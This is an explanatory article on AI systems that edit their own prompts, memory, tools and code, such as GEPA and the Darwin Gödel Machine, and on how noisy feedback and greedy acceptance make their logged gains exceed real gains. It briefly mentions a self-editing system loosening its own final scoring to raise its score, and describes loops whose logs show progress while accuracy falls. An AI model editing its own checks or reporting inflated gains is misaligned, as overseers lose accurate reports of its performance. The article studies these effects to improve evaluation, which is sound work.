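# Overoptimisation of Noisy Feedback by AI Systems That Edit Their Own Configuration

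## What is a self-editing AI system, and what feedback does it follow?

A large language model turns text into more text. To answer customers or repair software, it also needs instructions, stored notes, tools it can call, and a program that passes information between them. Engineers usually write these by hand. A self-editing AI system rewrites them itself. It attempts some tasks, examines the results, changes its own instructions or code, and keeps the changes that seem to help.

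Whether these edits help depends on the feedback, which is often noisy. A test may have only twenty questions, a log can be misleading about the cause of a failure, and a user who corrects an answer may be mistaken. A system that keeps editing until this feedback looks good may fit the errors in the feedback. This is called overoptimisation, which means optimising a signal until its score no longer tracks the quality it is meant to measure, or even rises as that quality falls.

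### The editable parts

The configuration of such a system is everything editable around a fixed model that shapes its behaviour. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), divides it into four parts, which it calls the "scaffold". Prompts are the written instructions that the model reads before it starts. Memory holds notes and past cases, along with the rules for fetching them. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a web search or a file editor. The controlling code determines what the model receives at each step, when it tries again and when it stops. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools as it goes, and engineers mostly call its configuration a harness. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) also counts output requirements and validation checks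 as part of the harness.

The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for editing the configuration instead. Nobody has to retrain anything, the method works on commercial models whose weights are secret, and an engineer can compare two versions of a text file line by line. The configuration also affects performance a good deal. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists results for different harnesses around the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. The model passes 58.0% of the tasks with the Claude Code harness and 76.4% with a harness written by the paper's automatic search.

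By Wei and colleagues' criteria, a self-editing system's revisions must persist into later runs, and so must its means of making further revisions. A system that only adds to a saved log under fixed rules therefore does not count. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, holding that a stored record matters once later behaviour uses it.

### One turn of the loop

Take an assistant that answers billing questions for a telephone company. One turn of its self-editing loop goes like this:

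1. The incumbent, the configuration now in use, attempts a batch of questions.
2. The system collects feedback: which answers were wrong, and a failure trace for each, meaning the record of the attempt with its steps, tool outputs and test results.
3. An editor, often the same model that answers the questions, reads this material and writes a candidate, a proposed replacement for the incumbent.
4. Candidate and incumbent both answer the selection set, the questions whose scores decide which changes to keep.
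5. The candidate replaces the incumbent or goes in the bin, and the next turn begins.

The simplest rule for the last step is greedy acceptance: keep any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write it down as follows. Let r(c, x) be 1 if configuration c gets task x right and 0 if it does not. For an incumbent c, a candidate c′ and n selection tasks, the measured gain is

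(1/n) · Σ [r(c′, xᵢ) − r(c, xᵢ)],

and greedy acceptance keeps the candidate if this number is above zero. Only discordant tasks, which one of the two gets right and the other gets wrong, contribute to the sum. If the candidate repairs five of 20 answers and breaks three, there are eight discordant tasks, the measured gain is 2/20, or 10 percentage points, and the candidate stays.

Wei and colleagues add the condition that a candidate may change the checks the agent runs on its own work, but not the final scoring. Otherwise the easiest way to raise a candidate's score would be to make the scoring more lenient.

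### Two examples: GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) edits only prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems that chain several model calls, each with its own prompt. The pool of candidates starts with only the original prompts. In each round, GEPA takes a parent from the pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback tasks. A reflecting model then receives the current prompt, the traces, the scores and any text the grader produced while scoring, such as a compiler's error message. It tries to identify which instruction led to which failure, and it rewrites one prompt. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the score improves, the candidate joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set (the selection set). When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on that set.

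GEPA chooses which prompt to edit next from those that hold the top score on at least one selection task. It drops any that another prompt dominates, then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks it leads. A prompt that leads on twelve tasks is three times as likely to be picked as one that leads on four. GEPA selects prompts this way because a search that always edits the prompt with the best overall score tends to get stuck refining one idea.

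The edits can be substantial. GEPA turned a one-line instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary into a page of advice, such as to search for the wider region when the summary covers only a small parish. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average test score over six benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 65.2.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits an agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one plain coding agent that had two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. DGM keeps an archive of agents and in each of 80 rounds picks a parent from it. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the sampling rule: the probability is proportional to

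σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is the share of tasks the agent solved, c the number of children it already has, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With equal numbers of children, an agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, DGM next picks either a random task that the parent failed or a general goal that DGM's designers wrote, such as avoiding empty answers. For a failed task, a reasoning model reads the log, including the results of tests that the parent could not see, and proposes an improvement that should not be specific to that issue. The parent then writes the change into its own code. As He points out, the parent sees only the proposal, not the failure.

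The child first attempts ten tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it goes on to 60 tasks, and the strongest children go on to 200. DGM adds every child that still works to the archive, even if it scores below its parent, so acceptance is not greedy. Scores influence which agents have descendants. Keeping lower-scoring children helped in the main run, where the best agent's ancestry includes two drops in performance. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% through changes such as viewing files by line range and making several attempts before choosing one.

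### From EURISKO to harness editing

Programs that edit themselves are older than language models. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, stored its own rules of thumb as objects that it could rewrite and test. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. Feedback was thus already the difficulty, which Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 avoided in theory by rewriting itself only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected reward. No one can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark instead.

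This work began around 2023 with prompt optimisers. ProTeGi had a model criticise a prompt's errors and use the criticism to rewrite it, while OPRO showed a model earlier prompts with their scores and had it write a better one. Other systems collected reusable pieces of code or notes from experience. GEPA and DGM followed in 2025, and in 2026 attention moved to whole harnesses. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7 to 77.0 with the model unchanged. According to *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), one agent in that system searches the records of successful and failed runs for root causes, and a different agent edits the code based on the findings.

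The amount of feedback available to these systems has grown enormously. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation produces about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of material for OPRO, 8,000 for GEPA, and up to 10 million for their own Meta-Harness, whose editor can open the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate. These figures are for the largest setting considered in each method's paper. More feedback is not necessarily better, though, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists feedback quality and independent validation among the field's central constraints.

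### Three kinds of feedback

Failure traces enter when the editor writes its proposal. They suggest what to change. They have no say in whether the change survives.

Evaluation scores serve as feedback, and so do the regressions they reveal, which are failures on tasks that an earlier configuration solved. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a case from an industrial avatar agent, in which developers approved each round of edits. The first round raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but lowered a second measure, effectiveness, to 84.16. After the second round, both were above 92. Two more rounds added rules for rare cases and lowered one or both measures again, so the developers stopped and went back to the version from the second round.

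User corrections enter earliest because they help define what counts as a failure. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts tax returns for accountants. The software compares its draft with the return the accountant filed and groups the differences that recur. After review, these become tests, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex edits the code to pass them. Codex then runs wider regression tests and submits the change to engineers. A difference between the draft and the filed return can be a real extraction error, but it can also be an accountant's preference or a figure carried over from the previous year. The review is meant to tell these apart. This matters because a correction that has become a test guides both the edit and the check on the edit. If a mistaken correction gets through review, the faulty edit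 made to satisfy it will also pass its test.

Any of the three can be unfaithful feedback, which misstates whether the system did well or why it failed.

### The signal and the quality behind it

The designers want the system to perform well on all the tasks it will meet, but the loop only has a grader's score on some tasks, and it treats a higher score as a better system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DGM rests on a "key assumption" of this sort, that a gain on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability. More generally, under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

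The measured gain of a candidate is its true gain plus two kinds of error. Random error comes from which tasks happen to be in the selection set and from the model's own variability between runs. Hu and Tang put its typical size at √(v/n), where n is the number of tasks and v is a variance that depends mainly on the share of discordant tasks. In their runs, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2. At v = 0.1, the error is about 8 percentage points with 16 tasks and 2 points with 256. Many edits change true performance by less than that. Repeatedly running the same 16 tasks removes the error from the model's variability, but only adding tasks reduces the error from task selection, and tasks cost money. GEPA already spends most of its runs on scoring candidates, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest a smaller validation set as one way to use fewer runs, which would make each score noisier.

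Systematic error does not shrink with more tasks. Suppose the billing assistant's grader wrongly passes one in ten long answers. A candidate whose only change is to write longer answers will then show a gain of about 10 points on average, whether the selection set has 16 questions or 16,000. Leniency that applies equally to the incumbent and the candidate cancels when their scores are subtracted, so the dangerous errors are those that an edit can exploit.

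Even random error averages out only for a candidate chosen before the scores are known. A loop that selects the candidate with the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick one whose score was raised by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

### Why the tasks need three separate sets

Suppose the billing assistant tells a Belgian customer that refunds take 30 days, when the right answer is 14. The editor sees the failure and adds "Refunds to Belgium take 14 days" to the prompt. The assistant now passes on the same question, but this shows only that the prompt contains the answer. The selection set has to consist of questions that are not among the feedback tasks, so that it can measure whether the edit helps or harms elsewhere.

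Suppose the editor writes ten candidates. None is an improvement, and each would get 70% of billing questions right in the long run. If their scores are independent, there is about a two in three chance that at least one gets 17 or more right on a selection set of 20 questions. The loop would then log an accuracy of at least 85% for the winner. An unbiased measurement requires a held-out set, which contains tasks that nobody used to propose or select changes. On that set, the winner will score around 70%.

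Hu and Tang define a configuration's inflation as its score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, which is 15 points here. They define overstatement as the gain measured on the selection set minus the held-out gain. If the original prompt happened to score 65% on the selection set and its held-out accuracy is also 70%, the logged gain is 20 points, the true gain is zero, and the overstatement is 20 points.

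Published systems differ in how well they keep the sets apart. GEPA has all three. DGM's main SWE-bench run used overlapping tasks to find failures, rank agents and report its result, although Zhang's team also tested the finished agents on other benchmarks. Wei and colleagues observe that Self-Harness, another system from 2026, repeatedly uses its "held-out" tasks to decide which edits to admit, so they are in effect selection tasks. Meta-Harness had an unseen test set for classifying texts, but on Terminal-Bench 2 it used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the reported result. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small and too expensive to split, and they instead checked the evolved harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. This check can find memorised answers, but it can't show whether a harness scored highest by luck.

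## Why does keeping whatever scores better exaggerate progress?

Among ten equally good prompts tested on 20 questions each, one will usually get a misleadingly high score by luck. In a real loop, however, some candidates are truly better than others, all are rewrites of the same incumbent, and the loop must also decide whether the best one should replace the incumbent. Hu and Tang built a statistical model of this decision that gives the size of the exaggeration.

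### What a measured gain consists of

In each round the editor writes K candidates, and the loop scores them and the incumbent on the same n tasks. The model splits the measured gain of candidate k into three parts:

mₖ = gₖ + u + ηₖ

The true gain, gₖ, is the change in accuracy over all the tasks the system could meet. The second term, u, is an error that all candidates in a round share, because the loop compares each with the same incumbent. If the incumbent happens to do unusually well on these n tasks, every candidate's gain looks smaller by the same amount. The last term, ηₖ, is the candidate's own error, which depends on how well these tasks happen to suit it.

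On newly drawn tasks both errors average zero. Their combined typical size is √(v/n), as given earlier, where v, the variance per task, is q − gₖ² and q is the share of discordant tasks. The billing assistant's candidate that repaired five of 20 answers and broke three had a measured gain of 10 percentage points. Estimated from those 20 questions, q is 0.4 and v is 0.39, so the typical error is √(0.39/20), or about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the gain.

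Comparing two candidates separates the two errors, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared error and leaves only the candidates' own errors. Half the per-task variance of this difference, written w, therefore comes from each candidate's own error. That error has variance e² = w/n, and the shared error has variance (v − w)/n. In Hu and Tang's runs, w was between 0.44 and 0.60 times v, so the two errors were about equally large.

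The true gains of the editor's candidates have mean μ and standard deviation s, so s measures how much the candidates in one round really differ. The model assumes that true gains and errors are independent and normally distributed.

μ can be negative even when the editor is trying to improve things. In Hu and Tang's runs, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the incumbent instruction on held-out tasks, depending on the model and the task, and the average effect was negative in every setting.

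### How far the best of K candidates overstates its gain

The shared error is the same for everyone in the round, so it has no influence on who wins. The winner is the candidate with the largest gₖ + ηₖ. This sum has the mean μ and the standard deviation

σ = √(s² + e²).

The largest of K such values is, on average, κσ above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16). The winner's expected measured gain is therefore μ + κσ.

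Only part of that lead over the other candidates is real. True differences account for a share

h = s² / (s² + e²)

of the variation among the candidates' scores, and with normal distributions the same share of the winner's lead is genuine on average. If true differences and own errors are equally large, half of the lead will disappear on new tasks. The winner's expected true gain is μ + hκσ, and the difference between the two expectations is the expected overstatement:

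(1 − h)κσ = κe²/σ.

Animal breeders have long used this reasoning. When a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, the offspring inherit just part of their parents' advantage, because some of those parents were heavy through good feeding or luck. The breeder's equation estimates the offspring's advantage by multiplying the parents' advantage by the heritable share, which corresponds to h.

Suppose now that rewrites of the billing assistant's prompt cost 2 points on average (μ = −2), with a true spread of 3 points (s = 3). The editor writes four per round, and w is 0.05. The formulas then give the following averages for the best-scoring candidate of a round:

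| Selection tasks | Own error e (points) | Real share of the lead h | Measured gain (points) | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 0.22 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 0.54 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 0.82 | +1.4 | +0.8 |

With 16 tasks in the selection set, the winner appears to gain 4.5 points but actually loses half a point. The average winner is worse than the incumbent until the set reaches about 40 tasks, and at 256 tasks it is better, although its apparent gain is smaller than at 16. Because the measured gain falls as the true gain rises, someone who compared two loops by their logs would prefer the one with the smaller, less reliable test.

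Writing more candidates helps, but it also increases the exaggeration. With 16 candidates and 16 tasks, the winner's true gain is about 0.5 points, one point better than with four candidates, but its measured gain rises to 9.2 points.

Hu and Tang tested the formula for h on runs in which they had scored every candidate on 600 held-out tasks. They repeatedly split those tasks in two, picked each round's best candidate using n tasks from one part, and checked its lead over its siblings on the other. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 tasks, the predicted real share differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the effects they had measured. The normal version overestimates the real share when a few rewrites are catastrophic, because these increase s without making the good candidates easier to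 tell apart. When candidates were selected on 16 tasks, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, for managers who estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even when the estimates are unbiased, the chosen project is worth less than its estimate on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high.

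In their simplest illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This is Hu and Tang's formula with K = 3 and s = 0, where the winner's lead comes entirely from error.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction gives a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, up from 0.22 in the original paper, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The curse therefore has little effect on an editor whose candidates differ by much more than the noise. Small rewrites of a mature prompt are close to the opposite case, because their true values differ little compared with the noise.

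The candidate with the highest score in a round is still the best bet, and in the worked example with 16 tasks it beats the average rewrite by 1.5 points. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, attributes the curse to the naive estimate of what a choice is worth, which is too high even when the choice itself is sound. The log can therefore record an inflated gain, and the loop may discard a better incumbent because of it.

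### Why accepting only apparent gains makes the bias worse

The formulas so far cover the best candidate from every round, including rounds where it scores below the incumbent. Greedy acceptance discards those rounds, so it keeps the ones with the most favourable errors.

A single candidate shows this most clearly. Let its true effect be minus one standard error, so that it is harmful by exactly the typical size of the noise. Over all possible selection sets its measured effect is right on average. But the loop accepts it only if the error exceeds one standard error in its favour, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages

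φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53

standard errors, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. With v = 0.1 and 16 tasks, one standard error is about 8 points. When the loop accepts this candidate, the log records a gain of about 4 points on average for a change that costs 8.

A loop exaggerates its progress even if it writes only one candidate per round and keeps it only if it scores better. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) describes the same overvaluation for any uncertain prospect that someone chooses because its estimate exceeds a threshold, and considers this the most general of these curses.

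The shared error had no effect on which candidate won, but it does affect whether the winner beats the incumbent and passes the filter. When the incumbent has bad luck in a round, every candidate looks better by comparison. If v is 0.1 in the worked example with 16 tasks, the winner passes in about three rounds out of four. On average, winners that pass appear to gain about 7.7 points but actually lose about 0.3, so the overstatement grows from 5 points to about 8.

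### How accuracy can fall while every change shows a gain

This is what Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. They call this form unavoidable, since every inexact metric has some noise. It is also fairly mild, because in their simple model selecting on the metric still improves the goal, but by less than the metric suggests.

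A self-editing loop can do worse than that because it compares candidates with the current configuration, which is often better than the average rewrite. The average true change from a rewrite, μ, is then negative. Selecting the highest-scoring candidate tends to give a change better than μ, but if μ is far enough below zero, that change is still harmful. When the errors are independent, keeping whatever scores better is the best rule for a single round only if μ is zero.

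Hu and Tang prove a result for the extreme case. All candidates are equally harmful (s = 0 and μ < 0), the distributions stay the same from round to round, and the loop draws fresh tasks each time. It then accepts a change with probability

p = Pr[u + e · max Zₖ > |μ|],

where the Zₖ are K independent standard normal draws. Each acceptance costs |μ| points, so accuracy falls by p|μ| per round on average. Every one of those acceptances enters the log as a gain, because the loop accepts nothing else. A larger K raises p and a larger n lowers it.

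Suppose every rewrite makes the assistant exactly 2 points worse, with K = 4, w = 0.05 and v = 0.1. With 16 tasks, p is about 0.71. After five rounds the assistant has lost about 7 points on average, while the gains recorded in its log total about 25 points. With 256 tasks, p falls to about 0.37, so the decline is slower but doesn't stop.

This proof covers a simplified loop. In practice, candidates differ, and rewrites may become less harmful once the incumbent has deteriorated. Hu and Tang also replayed single decisions from recorded runs, each time with a fresh selection set. With 16 tasks in the set, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.82). With 128 tasks, it raised accuracy by 0.50 points. These results support the prediction that greedy acceptance loses accuracy when the selection set is small, but they don't show accuracy declining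 over a whole run.

### What changes when the loop reuses its tasks

Most systems keep one selection set for the whole run instead of drawing fresh tasks for each decision, because tasks with reliable answers are expensive. In such a run, Hu and Tang's propositions cover only the first decision.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, name three sources of false promotions, meaning accepted changes that bring no true improvement. Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, and testing over many rounds creates more opportunities for a candidate to pass by chance. Both happen even with fresh tasks. Reusing tasks adds a third source, adaptive dependence, in which later candidates depend on how earlier ones did on the same tasks used to judge them. An editor that has seen which failures on those tasks disappeared after a change can write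 candidates that suit the tasks. Even an editor that never sees the tasks starts from an incumbent that was chosen for its scores on them.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) compares such a run to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whatever looks significant. It argues that a larger selection set only delays the problem, because the noise shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the size of the set, while the number of comparisons keeps growing.

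Reusing the same set of questions also limits how much progress the log can show. If each configuration keeps the score it first received, the logged gains add up to the last score minus the first. An assistant that starts with 14 of 20 questions right can log at most 30 percentage points of progress, over at most six accepted changes, because each change must add at least one correct answer. With fresh tasks there is no such limit, and a loop can accept harmful changes indefinitely.

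The same arithmetic turns a lucky score into a bar for everything that follows. On a reused set, the error in a measured gain is the candidate's score error minus the incumbent's. Suppose the billing assistant's incumbent has a true accuracy of 70% but got 17 of the 20 questions right, or 85%. A candidate now needs 18. If its errors are independent of the incumbent's, its chances look like this:

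| True accuracy of the candidate | Chance of beating a lucky 17 of 20 | Chance of beating a fair 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (useful) | 9% | 62% |
| 60% (harmful) | 0.4% | 13% |

Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. The lucky score blocks nearly all harmful changes, but also most of the useful ones. The score to beat can also rise. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has a 3.5% chance of scoring 18 or more, so over 20 rounds with four such candidates each, the system will very probably accept at least one. That candidate then sets a higher score to beat, although its true accuracy is the same.

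The original prompt's score can be misleadingly hard to beat, even though the prompt was never selected for scoring well. If several candidates fail to beat it, one explanation is that the tasks in the initial evaluation happened to suit it. Reusing those tasks preserves that advantage, and the rejections make this explanation more likely.

The subtraction behind lock-in is certain, but we can only guess how high the bar is in a real loop, because candidates are rewrites of the incumbent and may inherit its luck. If the incumbent scores well because one of its sentences happens to fit three of the 20 questions, a rewrite that keeps the sentence gets the same three questions right. When candidates inherit the whole error, it cancels out of the comparison and there is no bar.

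### Evidence for and against lock-in

When a task set is reused, an accepted change is overstated by however much the incumbent's inflation rises. Hu and Tang compared this overstatement with the value their model, which assumes fresh tasks, implies for accepted changes. The two agreed on average for changes accepted in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the tasks. With 16 tasks, the observed overstatement was 9.1 points and the model's value was 9.0, although single settings were off by up to 6 points. For changes accepted against an incumbent that had itself won on those tasks, the observed overstatement was 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model. The bar set by the incumbent's inflated score would produce this pattern, since a later candidate needs some of its luck just to match the incumbent's, but the comparison cannot isolate the bar as the cause.

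It is harder to tell whether the bar rejects useful changes. Hu and Tang tracked candidates in runs that reused 256 selection tasks. In the first round, 61% of candidates beat the incumbent on those tasks and 50% beat it on held-out tasks. In rounds 11 to 20, the shares were 1.7% and 16%. Nearly all of these late held-out gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so many of the apparent improvements that the loop rejected may not have been real. The share of candidates with larger held-out gains fell from 32% to 2.3%, roughly in step with the share that beat the incumbent on the selection tasks.

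Hu and Tang directly compared fresh and reused tasks in one small experiment on question classification, running the same loop three times with each kind and using 64 selection tasks. The runs with fresh tasks accepted 33 changes in total, of which 39% were harmful, while those with reused tasks accepted 16, of which 25% were harmful. Final held-out gains were 14.4 points with fresh tasks and 21.3 with reused tasks. On this evidence, the bar set by reusing tasks helped the loop more than it hindered it. However, three runs of each kind are few, the difference in harmful shares could be chance, and the fresh-task runs had fewer usable candidates per round.

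A proof from another field makes the result less surprising. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) analyses a simple program that randomly changes a string of bits and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a bit just before scoring.

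If the program scores the old string again at every comparison, it tolerates a noise rate of at most about (log L)/L² for a string of length L, because each new score could make a good string look bad. Keeping the first score, however lucky, lets it find the best string in time proportional to L² even when noise affects a constant share of evaluations. A falsely high score does less damage because the program can still move on once it finds a string that is truly that good. The billing assistant may not be able to recover this way, since perhaps no prompt reaches 85% with the given model.

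Results on hyperparameter optimisation, the automatic search for a learning algorithm's settings, suggest the opposite. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) warns that a long search on fixed validation data might favour settings that merely fit those data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied overtuning, in which a better validation score comes with worse real performance. When each setting was evaluated on a single validation split, drawing new splits during the search made overtuning rarer and smaller and led to settings that did better on test data.

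The two kinds of search may differ in how they treat the incumbent. Hu and Tang's fresh-task loop rescores the incumbent every round, and this rescoring is what causes the harm in Antipov and Doerr's proof. A search can instead score each new configuration on new data and keep the old scores unchanged. That would keep the protection of a fixed score without testing every configuration on the same tasks, but whether it would work for prompts and agent code is an open question.

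## How far do the reported gains of automated prompt search exceed the real ones?

A prompt search that selects on 16 to 30 tasks usually reports a gain well above the real one, and sometimes there is no real gain. With a few hundred selection tasks, the difference shrinks to a few points. Hu and Tang made the most detailed measurements, following complete runs of several kinds of prompt search and scoring the results on 600 held-out tasks.

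### Small models rewriting their own instructions

In Hu and Tang's experiments, small Qwen2.5 models started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model read the current instruction, a description of the task and four of its own failures, then wrote four new versions. The best of these replaced the current instruction if it met the greedy acceptance rule. The tasks came from three public collections: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer required), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

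The exploratory runs had a design flaw. The editor read failures from the selection set, so a larger set gave it more varied examples as well as a more reliable test. In a second study, Hu and Tang pre-registered their hypotheses, took the failures from a separate pool of 256 tasks, and drew 600 new held-out tasks. They ran each combination of model, task and selection-set size eight times with different random seeds. In the table, the real gain is the gain on the held-out tasks, and all figures are averages in percentage points.

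| Model and task | Real gain, 16 selection tasks | Real gain, 256 selection tasks | Final inflation, 16 tasks | Final inflation, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B model, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings and fell just short of significance in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058). More than half of the gap appeared early. With 16 tasks, it averaged 7.6 points above its starting level in the first three rounds and 13.6 points above it in rounds 11 to 20.

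The larger set also led to a better instruction on TREC, in seven of eight pairs of runs for the 1.5B model and in all eight for the 7B model. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points and could easily be chance. TREC left more room for improvement, since the 1.5B model began at about 10% accuracy. A glossary of all 50 question types, which Hu and Tang wrote by hand, raised that model only to 11.3%. The loop's best instructions also gave worked examples and prescribed the form of the answer, so part of the large gain probably came from getting a weak model to answer in a usable form. For the 7B model, the same glossary raised accuracy by 17 points, nearly as much as 20 rounds of automated search did.

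In the eight pre-registered runs on Banking77, the loop did little damage, but its log showed substantial progress where there was none. Selection scores rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy changed by −0.6 points on average and fell in four of the runs. Three earlier exploratory runs with 16 selection tasks had looked like the selection model's worst case, in which the loop gets worse while its log shows progress. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on average in those runs, but the fall was not statistically significant and did not replicate.

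As the previous section described, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round beat the incumbent. A more capable editor made little difference. When a 14B model wrote instructions for the 1.5B model, 9 to 20% of its later rewrites helped. The 14B model did write better first drafts for TREC, where the final real gains rose to between 26 and 33 points.

### When the starting prompt is already good

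A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first round accounted for 90 to 112% of the final gain, so the other 19 rounds added almost nothing on average. Hu and Tang therefore restarted this loop from a competent instruction that one of its earlier runs had produced.

With 16 selection tasks, the restarted loops reported an average gain of 14.8 points on TREC, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On Banking77, they reported a gain of 11.7 points, but the real gain was 0.2. With 256 tasks, they reported gains of 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, compared with real gains of 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs per setting after seeing the results of the first four, so these figures are weaker evidence than the pre-registered ones. They matter because a self-editing system in regular use mostly edits a configuration that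 already works, as these loops did.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

The same problem appears in the validation scores of two established prompt optimisers. GEPA, described earlier, reuses one selection set throughout the run. MIPROv2 has a model write a fixed list of instructions at the start (16 in this experiment), then searches the list with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. Hu and Tang ran each five times per setting, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and the larger Qwen3.8-27B as the editor. The GEPA figures are for a budget of 1,000 metric calls, where one call scores one prompt on one task.

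| Optimiser and task | Reported gain, 16 selection tasks | Real gain, 16 tasks | Reported gain, 256 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 tasks, GEPA's reported gain on TREC was twice the real gain, and nearly all of its reported gain on Banking77 was illusory. GSM8K had little room for improvement because the task model already solved 95% of the problems. A longer search did not help, since in new runs with 16 tasks and 2,250 calls, the reported gain on TREC was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5.

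The results that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA come from separate test sets, so they do not contain this bias. The inflated figure is what someone sees after running GEPA on 16 examples of their own without a test set.

### Why a larger validation set did not give GEPA a better prompt

In the table, GEPA's real gain is almost the same with 16 and 256 selection tasks. Scoring each new prompt in the pool takes one call per task, so a budget of 1,000 calls allowed about three candidates and three to five rewriting steps with 256 tasks, but around 40 rewriting steps with 16. With the larger set, GEPA chose more reliably but among far fewer prompts, and the two effects roughly cancelled. At 2,250 calls, the pool held 9 prompts with 256 tasks and 91 with 16, and the real gain still did not grow with the size of the selection set.

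Comparing two versions of MIPROv2 removes this trade-off. Both had practically the same 16 instructions to choose from and the same number of trials, so they differed only in the quality of the measurement, with one version using 16 tasks and the other a larger set. On TREC, the larger set raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points, with an improvement in all five pairs of runs, but required 16 times as much evaluation. In three of the ten runs with 16 tasks, six to nine instructions tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the original prompt.

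A small selection set can therefore be sensible when the budget is limited, as long as nobody uses its score to measure the improvement. But it does miss better prompts. On TREC, Hu and Tang scored about a dozen prompts from each of GEPA's 16-task pools on the held-out set, and the best beat the returned prompt by 4.9 points on average. That margin is probably somewhat too high, because it also comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

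### Gaps in other prompt searches

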